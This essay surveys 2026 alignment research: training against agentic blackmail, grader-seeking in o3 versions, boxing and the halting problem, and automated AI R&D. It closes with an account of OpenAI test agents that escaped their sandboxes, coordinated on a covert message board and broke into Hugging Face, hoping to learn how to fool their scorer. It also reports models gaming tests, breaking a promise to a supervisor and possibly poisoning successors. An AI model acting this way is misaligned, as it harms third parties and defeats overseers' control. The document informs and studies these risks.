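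They first tried the obvious remedy of training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations, but this only reduced the rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons brought the rate down to about 3%. With nearly three times as much data, it fell to about 1%.

The researchers then used examples that looked quite different from the tests. In these examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice but did not have to act itself. They worked as well as the best of the earlier training, with only a twenty-eighth as much text. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude revised its answers to fit its "constitution", Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

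Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. Training on a large set of these cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment on a small model, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. So alignment training can carry over to situations quite unlike those in the training data, as people who believe in rehearsals would hope.

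The same experiments also show how a rehearsal can mislead. Training on imitations of the test improved the score on it but did not reduce misbehaviour on a separate automated audit. Anthropic used such imitations to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had this training. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of AI models, says in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's misalignment tests because it recognised them as tests.

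Chen, Wen and Kirchner (August 2026) reported more encouraging results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents look for ways to fix ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The agents could propose a training method, try it for about half an hour on one chip, and use the results to improve it. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents had not used, in long conversations designed to expose bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Carrying a fix over to a larger model is similar to the steps that gradual progress requires. But researchers already knew how to measure these problems, and the larger models were not dangerous.

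Another study from the summer of 2026 suggests why good behaviour might fail to carry over. In reinforcement learning, a model may learn to do what the developer wants, or it may learn to get high scores from the "grader", usually a program or another AI model. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell them apart.

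The researchers, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, made two copies of a model and trained them on fake documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewarded a certain behaviour and that OpenAI's leaders wanted the opposite. The other learned the reverse. Simply telling the model these things in its instructions would have been less reliable, because it might have suspected a test. The researchers then compared how often each copy showed the behaviour:

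grader gap = (rate when the grader wants it and the leaders do not) − (rate when the leaders want it and the grader does not)

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader, and a negative gap means it sides with OpenAI's leaders. To check the method, the researchers trained three models, each to please either the grader, users or the leaders. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each model had learned to please.

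They then examined versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of reinforcement learning. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, which it then turned out to need to finish its task. A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, a gap of 78 percentage points. In an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%, a gap of 16 points. The researchers also tested harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions again sided more with the grader, while their preferences between other parties changed much less.

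These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the results do not show how the finished product behaves. The strength of the trend also varied between tasks. In the promise test, the fake documents may have made the model behave more honestly, whichever party they favoured. Still, the late version was honest mostly when it believed that honesty would score well. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the work, Højmark and colleagues warn that such a model may do well on alignment tests and then behave differently when grading is absent or can no longer constrain it. A system past the threshold could be in that position. Training against bad behaviour may not help either if the model learns only what the grader rewards.

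*Returning to ARC* raises the related possibility that very capable models will learn to game their training however developers set it up. Much research on shaping how models learn would then fail for the same reason, so many separate projects would offer less safety than they seem to.

Anthropic's interpretability team has also become more cautious. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also expects rehearsals to become harder to monitor. Researchers have relied on reading the reasoning that models write before they answer, but Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is also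 harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team therefore wants to inspect the models' internal activity directly.

Together these results count against both extreme views. Some of what researchers learn from weak models holds in somewhat different situations and for somewhat stronger models, so Christiano was right that experiments teach something. But a model that scores well on a familiar test can still behave badly elsewhere, and more reinforcement learning can make the problem worse. Kutasov and colleagues, whose findings are among the most hopeful, do not believe their methods would be enough to align a superintelligence.

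### Testing in isolation and the halting problem

Philosophers and computer scientists have for years discussed testing a powerful system on a sealed computer and not letting it out if it turns out to be dangerous. This idea, often called "boxing", might let developers avoid the first critical try. A common objection is that a completely sealed system is useless, while any channel through which it can give answers also lets it influence people.

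Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) made a more ambitious objection in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published in 2021. They argued mathematically that no method of containment can be perfect, building on a result by Alan Turing about computer programs.

Some programs eventually stop, while others run forever. The halting problem is to find a method that can tell which will happen for any program and any input. Turing proved that no such method exists. If a program called Halt always gave the right answer, a programmer could use it to write another program, Contrary. Contrary would take the code of any program and use Halt to check whether that program stops when given its own code as input. If the answer is yes, Contrary runs forever, and if the answer is no, it stops. When Contrary is given its own code, it therefore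 does the opposite of Halt's answer. Halt is wrong in this case, so no program can always give the right answer.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to a program that checks whether other programs are dangerous:

1. Suppose there is a program called Harm. Given any program R and any input D, it always finishes and correctly reports whether running R on D would harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which first runs T on I and then, if T stops, runs a routine that is certain to harm people.
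3. T is only a calculation with no connection to the outside world, so it harms nobody. If T stops, HaltHarm goes on to the harmful routine. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never gets that far. So HaltHarm is harmful exactly when T stops.
4. Use Harm to check HaltHarm. The answer is "harmful" if T stops and "harmless" if it runs forever.
5. Harm has now solved the halting problem for T and I, which could be any program and any input. Since that is impossible, Harm cannot exist.

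For example, T might search through the whole numbers for an exception to some mathematical conjecture and stop if it finds one. HaltHarm is then safe exactly when the conjecture is true, so a perfect safety checker would have to settle every conjecture of this kind.

To extend their result from programs to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program that an ordinary computer can run, and that it can take at least one action that harms people. They call it containable if some control strategy would stop it whenever it was going to do harm and otherwise let it act. Such a strategy would need Harm, a procedure that decides whether any given program will harm people. No such procedure can exist, so they conclude that perfect containment is impossible.

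### What the proof leaves open

The theorem rules out a single method that gives the right answer for every possible program, but people can still show that some programs are safe. A program that prints the number seven and stops is obviously safe, and mathematicians can prove more complex programs safe too. Alfonseca and colleagues mention formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check software for systems such as train scheduling. They doubt it could help with a superintelligence, because it works only for restricted kinds of programs, and a superintelligence would be extremely complicated and would respond to the whole state of the world. Their doubt is sensible, but it concerns practical difficulty and does not follow from the theorem.

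Alfonseca and colleagues' own example of a hard problem illustrates the difference. A "busy beaver" is the program that writes the most symbols before stopping, among all programs of a given size for a very simple kind of computer. No general method can identify busy beavers. In 2016 Alfonseca and colleagues noted that even among programs with only five internal states, about 40 were still in doubt. In 2024 an online group of amateurs and professionals settled the five-state case by finding arguments for particular programs, which the theorem does not rule out, and had a computer check the proof.

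A developer can also refuse to run anything it cannot show to be safe. Suppose a checker labels each program safe, dangerous or unknown, and the developer runs only those labelled safe. The checker will sometimes reject a harmless program, but it never has to approve a dangerous one, and the proof does not rule out such a checker. It would not meet the paper's definition of containment, which requires the developer to allow every harmless program. However, a checker this careful might reject every AI system powerful enough to be useful. No one can currently prove a frontier model safe in this sense, so for now following this policy strictly would mean not running advanced AI at all.

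Turing's theorem also concerns computers with unlimited memory and programs that may run forever. Real computers have limited memory, so in principle one could work out everything a given program might do on a given input. This is not much use in practice because the number of possibilities is enormous.

The theorem also applies to ordinary software. As Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has a general way to prove that a phone app will not set off a nuclear war, yet people use their phones without worrying about it. They call this "practical safety", and they are unsure whether anyone could have the same confidence in a superintelligence. Computability theory cannot settle that question, which depends on the system, how secure the box is and how well people understand what is inside. In July 2026, agents far short of superintelligence got out of an OpenAI test environment, which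 suggests that practical failures may matter long before theoretical limits do.

Even a perfect box would not remove the problem that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Good behavior inside the box shows only how the system acts while it is confined and may know that it cannot get out. To benefit fully from the system, people would eventually have to act on its advice or give it access to the world, and that would be the first critical try.

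## The automation of AI research and the fear of an intelligence explosion

Gradual progress would give alignment researchers time to study each AI model before the next one arrives. They would lose much of that time if AI took over the research that produces new models, and AI already does a good part of that research. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) conclude that such automation could compress years of progress into months or less, though they call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed.

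Chan's 21 co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, are also co-authors, and both work at companies that are trying to automate AI research. They can see evidence that outsiders cannot, though their companies benefit when people believe that their models are powerful.

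The report focuses on software, meaning better algorithms, training data and code. Better chips would speed up AI too, but the factories that make them take years to build. A company that finds a better training method can use it on its next model and put that model to work on research almost at once.

Experts were divided on the automation of AI research when CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on it in July 2025. Some saw the use of AI in research as a sign that full automation was coming, while others saw it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. Much more evidence has appeared since then, most of it from AI companies.

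### How much of the research AI does

The most quoted figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that as of May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase. Before February 2025 the share was in the low single digits. This figure counts lines of code, and writing code is only one part of research. A broader measure is the share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues give Anthropic's figures for this as 1% in March 2026 and 26% in August. The share rose very fast, but in August people were still closely involved in about three quarters of the work.

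Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time writing code and the other half on work that all code requires but AI cannot speed up. Even if coding became instant, they could only double their output, a point raised in discussion of an analysis by Thomas Kwa of METR. Since the amount of code rose eightfold, either AI is speeding up some of the other work too, or engineers are producing a lot of code that would not have been worth their time before. Anthropic gives examples of such code, including clean-up work that staff had put off for years.

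In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median estimate was about four times as much. People are poor judges of this, and Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

In a more controlled test, each new Claude model tries to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. These results show that Claude has become very good at a task with a fixed goal and a clear score. They do not mean that Anthropic can train real models 52 times faster, because the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code was.

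Claude is less good at deciding what to do. Anthropic picked 129 moments from real research sessions because the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked various models for the next step. In 64% of these cases, a separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice. But on 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

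In another experiment, Claude agents worked on the open AI safety problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. They designed all the experiments themselves, but humans had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

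OpenAI's figures mostly measure how much its researchers use AI. By mid-August 2026, agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, according to *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026). The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest users more than $7,000. These figures measure effort, so eight hours that an agent spends on a bad idea count as much as eight hours spent solving the problem.

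OpenAI also found that the agents' success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI believes it now has an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

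None of these figures measures how much faster the models are improving. The most thorough outside estimate is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the present acceleration to AI. As Lorica notes, the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR also acknowledged that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted could be interpreted in several ways.

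A twofold acceleration is much smaller than an eightfold increase in code or a fourfold increase in output, as one would expect if research also depends on things AI does not multiply, such as computing power. Estimates differ on how much labour would have to speed up to double the pace of progress. Anthropic has put the necessary gain at about ten times what it observed, or roughly fortyfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a guess of only about fivefold. If the lower figure is right, companies may be close to a much faster pace without any further breakthrough.

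### A sudden fall in pretraining loss

Another possible sign of acceleration appeared in November 2026, when OpenAI published data on how well its models predict text after pretraining. The usual measure is "loss", the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers use this measure to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. (Perplexity is the same quantity without the logarithm.) He published OpenAI's figures as a first step, although they would help competitors see where the company stood.

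*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses these figures for METR. They show the loss of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5 in 2022, on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the models had not seen in training. Until February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability a model typically gives to the right continuation used to grow by about 2% a year and is now growing by about 17%.

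Unlike most tests, loss stays useful as models improve, because they do not reach a perfect score. But it does not show why progress sped up, and AI doing research is only one possible reason. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), by an online commentator, offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Then, in about March 2026, it produced a model known as Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as the result of two years of research. On this account, the company fixed its problems, applied a backlog of human ideas all at once, and then used computing power it could not exploit before. gw does not claim to know that this happened but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

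The next few models should help show which explanation is right. A company can use up a backlog only once, so if gw is right, the loss should soon go back to falling more slowly. If AI is driving the change, the loss should keep falling at least as fast as it is now.

It is also unclear how much the fall in loss matters for what models can do. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that ECI and MCI, two indexes that combine many tests of ability, show no similar break. In a note of 5 December, METR offered the hypothesis that models may differ in how well they use the chance to write longer answers.

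### How the loop could run away

For AI's help with research to become an intelligence explosion, the gains would have to grow faster than the difficulty of finding further improvements.

AI could add far more research labour than leading companies now have, since they employ only thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10¹³ tokens, or small pieces of text, per day. In one set of tests, models produced an average of about 5 × 10⁵ tokens on AI research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by up to a factor of ten. The calculation assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models, and it leaves no computing power for OpenAI's customers. However, 1% of the 20 million would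 still be 200,000 researchers.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who are both among Chan's co-authors, examined what such a workforce might do in a 2025 paper. Their model depends on a number called r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency is the amount of AI work that a fixed set of chips can do. Cumulative effort is all the research that anyone has done so far. The model assumes that AI supplies all the new effort, and it works like this:

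1. By the definition of r, one doubling of efficiency requires multiplying the cumulative effort by 2^(1/r). With r = 2, that is about 1.41. With r = 0.7, it is about 2.69.
2. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the doubling before it.
3. Each doubling also lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so research goes twice as fast.
4. The time for each doubling is therefore 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times the time for the previous one.

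If r is above 1, this ratio is below 1 and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, progress slows down. The table shows what happens when the first doubling takes four months.

| | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 0.71 | 1 | 1.35 |
| First doubling | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| Second doubling | 2.8 months | 4 months | 5.4 months |
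| Third doubling | 2 months | 4 months | 7.2 months |
| Fourth doubling | 1.4 months | 4 months | 9.8 months |
| Fifth doubling | 1 month | 4 months | 13.1 months |
| Time for all five | 11.2 months | 20 months | 39.5 months |

With r = 2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that an infinite number of doublings would take only 4 ÷ (1 − 0.71), or about 14 months. Nothing can become infinitely efficient, so the model must fail before then. The tenth doubling would take about five days and the twentieth about four hours, whereas training a frontier model can now take three months or more. Some problems also have to be solved in order, and there is a limit to how efficient software can be on a given chip. As researchers approach that limit, r has to fall below 1. The model can only show whether progress would speed up or slow down at first. How far an explosion would go depends on how much room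 for improvement is left, which nobody knows.

### Estimates of r

Chan and colleagues rely on estimates by Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data from three areas of AI research. The central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, with wide 90% intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. In two of the three areas, then, r could well be below 1.

To see how fast progress might become, Chan and colleagues use a slightly more general equation:

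dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is software quality and E is research labour. λ measures how strongly added labour speeds up research, β measures how much harder ideas become to find, and r is λ/β. The simple model above is the case in which λ is 1. After full automation, E grows in proportion to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Ho and Whitfill's central estimates average λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes four and a half months, progress is more than ten times faster after about 17 months, so a year's progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

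The value of λ, 1.40, is surprisingly high. It means that twice as many researchers would make progress about 2.6 times as fast. But Chan and colleagues list duplicated effort among the frictions that would slow the loop down, and duplication should make λ lower than 1. If λ is set to exactly 1 and r stays the same, the 17 months become about 23. That would still be a dramatic acceleration, but the six-month difference shows how much the timing depends on λ, which nobody has measured well.

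The data have other weaknesses, which Chan and colleagues discuss. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting people who had published papers in each area, so the result depends on how they defined each area. Computing power grew rapidly in the same period, and some of the progress they credited to ideas may have come from that growth, which would make their estimate of r too high. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after pretraining, which would make them too low.

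A newer model, from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), separates capability gains, which let AI do a larger share of research tasks, from efficiency gains, which let it do more of the tasks it can already handle. In this model, an explosion requires both kinds of progress to be fast enough. Tadepalli estimates that capability progress probably is fast enough and that efficiency progress is right on the borderline. An explosion occurred in 49% of simulations that varied the uncertain inputs. Efficiency progress was the largest source of uncertainty, so better data on it would help a great deal.

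Both analyses are about a future in which AI can do research without increasing amounts of human help. Chan and colleagues say productivity gains so far are too small to set off an intelligence explosion, but they think newer systems are probably getting close.

### What could hold the loop back

Computing power may be the most serious obstacle. AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and a million artificial researchers sharing the same chips would spend much of their time waiting. More efficient software lets a given experiment run with less computing power, but it also lets companies train more powerful models on the same chips. If a useful experiment has to be a fixed fraction of the size of the best model, experiments will grow enough to cancel out the gains in efficiency. A study that Chan and colleagues cite found that a software explosion could not happen under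 that condition.

Whether experiments have to grow in this way is an open question. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and AI might find better ways to do so. But a small experiment might miss what happens at full size. OpenAI's data do not help much to settle the question, because its researchers were running a record number of experiments per person in August 2026, but the company's computing power had also grown significantly since 2025.

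Another objection is that AI will speed up only some of the work, and the rest will limit overall progress. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI makes 90% of a job instantaneous and leaves the other 10% unchanged, the whole job goes only ten times faster. Anthropic has already run into this problem, because its staff cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

Anthropic replies that AI rarely advances through sudden insights. Most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. If people still have to do 5% of the work, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to twentyfold, which would still be alarming. The law also assumes that people's share stays fixed, whereas AI has been taking over more of it. But nobody has good data on which tasks will be hard to automate, and today's models still have trouble with tasks that experienced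 researchers can do. GPT-6, for instance, fails some of OpenAI's tests of finding faults in research code.

Training runs take time, and adding researchers does not necessarily shorten them. Developers could partly avoid this delay by improving an existing model instead of training a new one. Data could also run short, because the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. In programming and mathematics, models can learn from their own attempts instead. This is partly true of AI research, since an agent can try a change and measure the result. It is much less true of biology, because experiments on living things are slow and expensive. An explosion might therefore produce systems that are superhuman at AI research and computing long before they are superhuman at everything else.

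Research can also bring diminishing returns. Chip design, farming and drug development have needed more and more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, expects "lossy" self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors but friction reduces the gain each time. In the model, this would mean a low r, which is compatible with the evidence because the intervals are so wide.

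A low r would prevent runaway growth, but automation could still cause a large one-time speed-up. If r is again 0.7 and automation suddenly multiplies research effort by ten, the first doubling takes 0.4 months instead of four, and each later one takes 1.35 times as long as the one before. The first eight doublings, which together make software 256 times more efficient, take about 11 months instead of the 32 they would take at the old pace. The ninth is the first to take longer than four months. A shortage of computing power could shrink this jump too, because ten times as much labour would not mean ten times as many experiments.

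Whether r is above or below 1 therefore matters less than it might seem when deciding how cautious to be. Sceptics have good reasons to doubt that progress would accelerate without limit, but weaker reasons to rule out a year in which AI improves several times faster than it does now. Such a year could be enough to take a company past the threshold.

### The danger inside the company

The whole process could take place without a company releasing anything. The model would do its research on the company's own machines, and the first model it produced would also stay inside the company. Outsiders might notice only that the company's next release was surprisingly good, or that it had stopped releasing models. Chan and colleagues say that existing reporting rules either do not properly cover the internal use of AI for research or do not specify what companies have to report.

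They describe three risks. AI abilities could grow faster than society can adapt, people could lose oversight and control of the systems, and whoever has the best AI could escape the usual checks on power.

The first risk depends partly on the field. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders can both use AI, and may move at a similar speed. Defenders are at more of a disadvantage in biology. AI could speed up the design of both a virus and a vaccine, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each person.

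Loss of oversight is the risk most closely tied to internal use. As people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to notice a problem and may lose the expertise to fix it. They could have other AI systems monitor the work, but nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. For example, a misaligned model might deliberately "poison" the development of its successor. Anthropic also worries that the rare misbehaviour of today's models could compound from one generation to the next, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them".

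Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. If research were going ten times faster, as in Chan and colleagues' calculation, six weeks would bring more than a year of progress at today's pace. The company might replace a model several times before its safety team had finished studying it, and that model might have designed its replacements. A developer could cross the threshold during ordinary research, without anyone deciding to run a dangerous experiment.

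OpenAI points out that an automated AI researcher could also do alignment research. A faster pace might do little harm if safety work sped up as much as everything else, but this is unlikely to happen by default. Agents do best when a computer can score their work, and it is far easier to score whether code runs faster than whether a model would behave well in an unfamiliar situation. AI agents have already found good fixes for known alignment failures, but human researchers had first worked out how to measure those failures. An intelligence explosion may also speed up AI abilities more than companies' deliberation or society's capacity to respond, as Ord (2026) warns in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Committees and parliaments would not speed up to match. OpenAI admits that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

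The third risk exists even if AI systems do exactly as they are told. Governments, courts and rival companies can restrain one another only while none of them can vastly outthink the rest. A state might turn a small lead in military AI into a decisive one, and rivals who feared this might attack first. Inside a country, a few people with secret access to a powerful system could use it to persuade officials or break into their computers. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that all these effects are uncertain. AI might spread quickly enough to preserve the balance of power, and some of its abilities might help defenders most.

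### What the report recommends

Chan and colleagues want governments to find out what is happening inside AI companies, to develop ways to steer or slow an intelligence explosion, and to prepare society for its effects. They argue that this work has to start in advance because an explosion would move faster than normal lawmaking.

For the first aim, governments could require companies to report how much of their research AI does, how quickly their algorithms are improving, and any incidents involving their internal systems. They could also ask how companies divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and running AI, which would allow much better estimates of r. Independent auditors could test a model before a company uses it internally, or work permanently inside the company, as inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission do at power plants. This part of the programme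 is the easiest to defend because the information would be useful whether or not an intelligence explosion is coming. METR's work at Anthropic shows that outsiders can learn a lot this way, but also that a company may redact most of the important evidence if the law allows it.

To slow an explosion, governments could set safety conditions for continued development or limit how much AI abilities may increase in a given period. Such a limit would address the danger directly by keeping some time between one model and the next. It would also require a measure of ability that companies cannot easily manipulate. Researchers have not agreed on one, as the disagreement between pretraining loss and the two indexes shows. Governments might also want the means to stop particular research projects in data centres. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse such powers, for instance by slowing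 every company but a favoured one, and that delay would postpone medical and other benefits.

International agreements would need ways to check compliance. Two of the companies involved say they would welcome a slower pace. Anthropic supports a slowdown that other leading developers join and that outsiders can verify. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes an essay in which Pachocki calls for voluntary slowdowns and mandatory safety rules.

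Governments could prepare for the effects by writing emergency plans for a loss of control, building up defences against engineered diseases, and making sure courts and citizens have AI tools good enough to challenge officials who misuse theirs.

Chan and colleagues also suggest running certain tests and uses of automated AI researchers in isolated environments, such as networks with no outside connection. Isolation would make it harder for a system to copy itself elsewhere or for a thief to steal it. But it would do little to stop a flawed model from passing its faults on to its successor, because that can happen entirely inside the network.

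## The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI agents under test

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share AI models and data, though nobody had told them to. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills internally, and they were supposed to have no access to the internet or to one another. Most of them ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

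### What OpenAI was testing

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and use weaknesses in software. Each agent gets a program and has to use one particular weakness in it to retrieve hidden data, called a flag. OpenAI runs such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs. It had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, to see the most they could do. It relied on sandboxes to contain the agents. These are isolated virtual computers meant to let an agent run programs without affecting anything outside.

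METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and only a few of its staff used it.

OpenAI had in effect given very persistent agents many problems with no answer, and some agents had days to work on them. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs have no solution that uses the required weakness. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

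### Warnings in May and June

The trouble began two months earlier, in May, when agents in training started leaving each other notes on a shared internal service, at first to ask for missing files. The notes grew into an unauthorised message board, and by 26 May some agents had also reached the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed an agent using both, but the leaders who handled the next incident did not know about the message board or understand what it meant.

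On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using a message board and exploring the internal network. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later, the agents' activity crashed the shared service. Responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They closed the weakness they knew about and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board. Testing resumed on 7 July.

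### The attack on Hugging Face

By the next evening, agents were back on the internet and had a new message board. One agent, stuck on an impossible task, posted a request for ideas, and within a few hours more than 50 others were writing to the board. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. The agents shared ways of cheating and divided up the work, and some began coordinating the rest. The most active early coordinator sent hundreds of assignments.

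On 11 July, agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to administrator-level access in several of the company's computing clusters. About 700 agents took part. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack started, more than 90% joined in. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face recorded 17,600 actions, most of which failed. But failed actions did little to set the agents back, and hundreds of them could keep trying at once.

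The attack slowed early on 12 July, when many agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at about the same time. METR doesn't know why, but thinks an outside process probably shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Some of them noticed they had lost access and attributed it to maintenance or heavy traffic.

Hugging Face had found the intruders with the help of its own AI monitoring. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack run entirely by AI agents, but the company did not yet know whose they were. It first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters, of the kind switched off for OpenAI's agents, blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then used a model that anyone can download and run.

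OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents were attacking its internal network. They gained administrator control of a research cluster on 19 July, and a security alert that day prompted a wider investigation. On 20 July, investigators found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored, realised that the two incidents were probably connected, and told Hugging Face. OpenAI shut down the tests and went public on 21 July. Hugging Face had noticed the attack and ended it a week before OpenAI understood that its own agents were responsible.

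### Who was harmed

The agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, copied passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private collections of the company's code. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that they also reached five customer datasets that seemed related to test material. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and data, but it still had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and keep staff working around the clock.

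Others had smaller losses. In a statement it updated during July, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had used four accounts belonging to outsiders on four other online services, one to store data and another to relay the attack. They also took over a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

### Why the agents did it

In its first statement, OpenAI said the models had broken in to get the test's solutions. METR reports a different motive. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce correct flags without solving the tasks. But they had concluded from the research paper about ExploitGym that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. They hoped to find clues on Hugging Face's computers about how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

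They were mistaken, because OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had, so the attack did not help them.

METR had an AI model read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and classify their motives. About 60% mainly wanted to understand the scorer or get its code, while about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully. Still, the agents' focus on scoring fits Højmark and colleagues' finding that later versions of o3 sided more with the grader.

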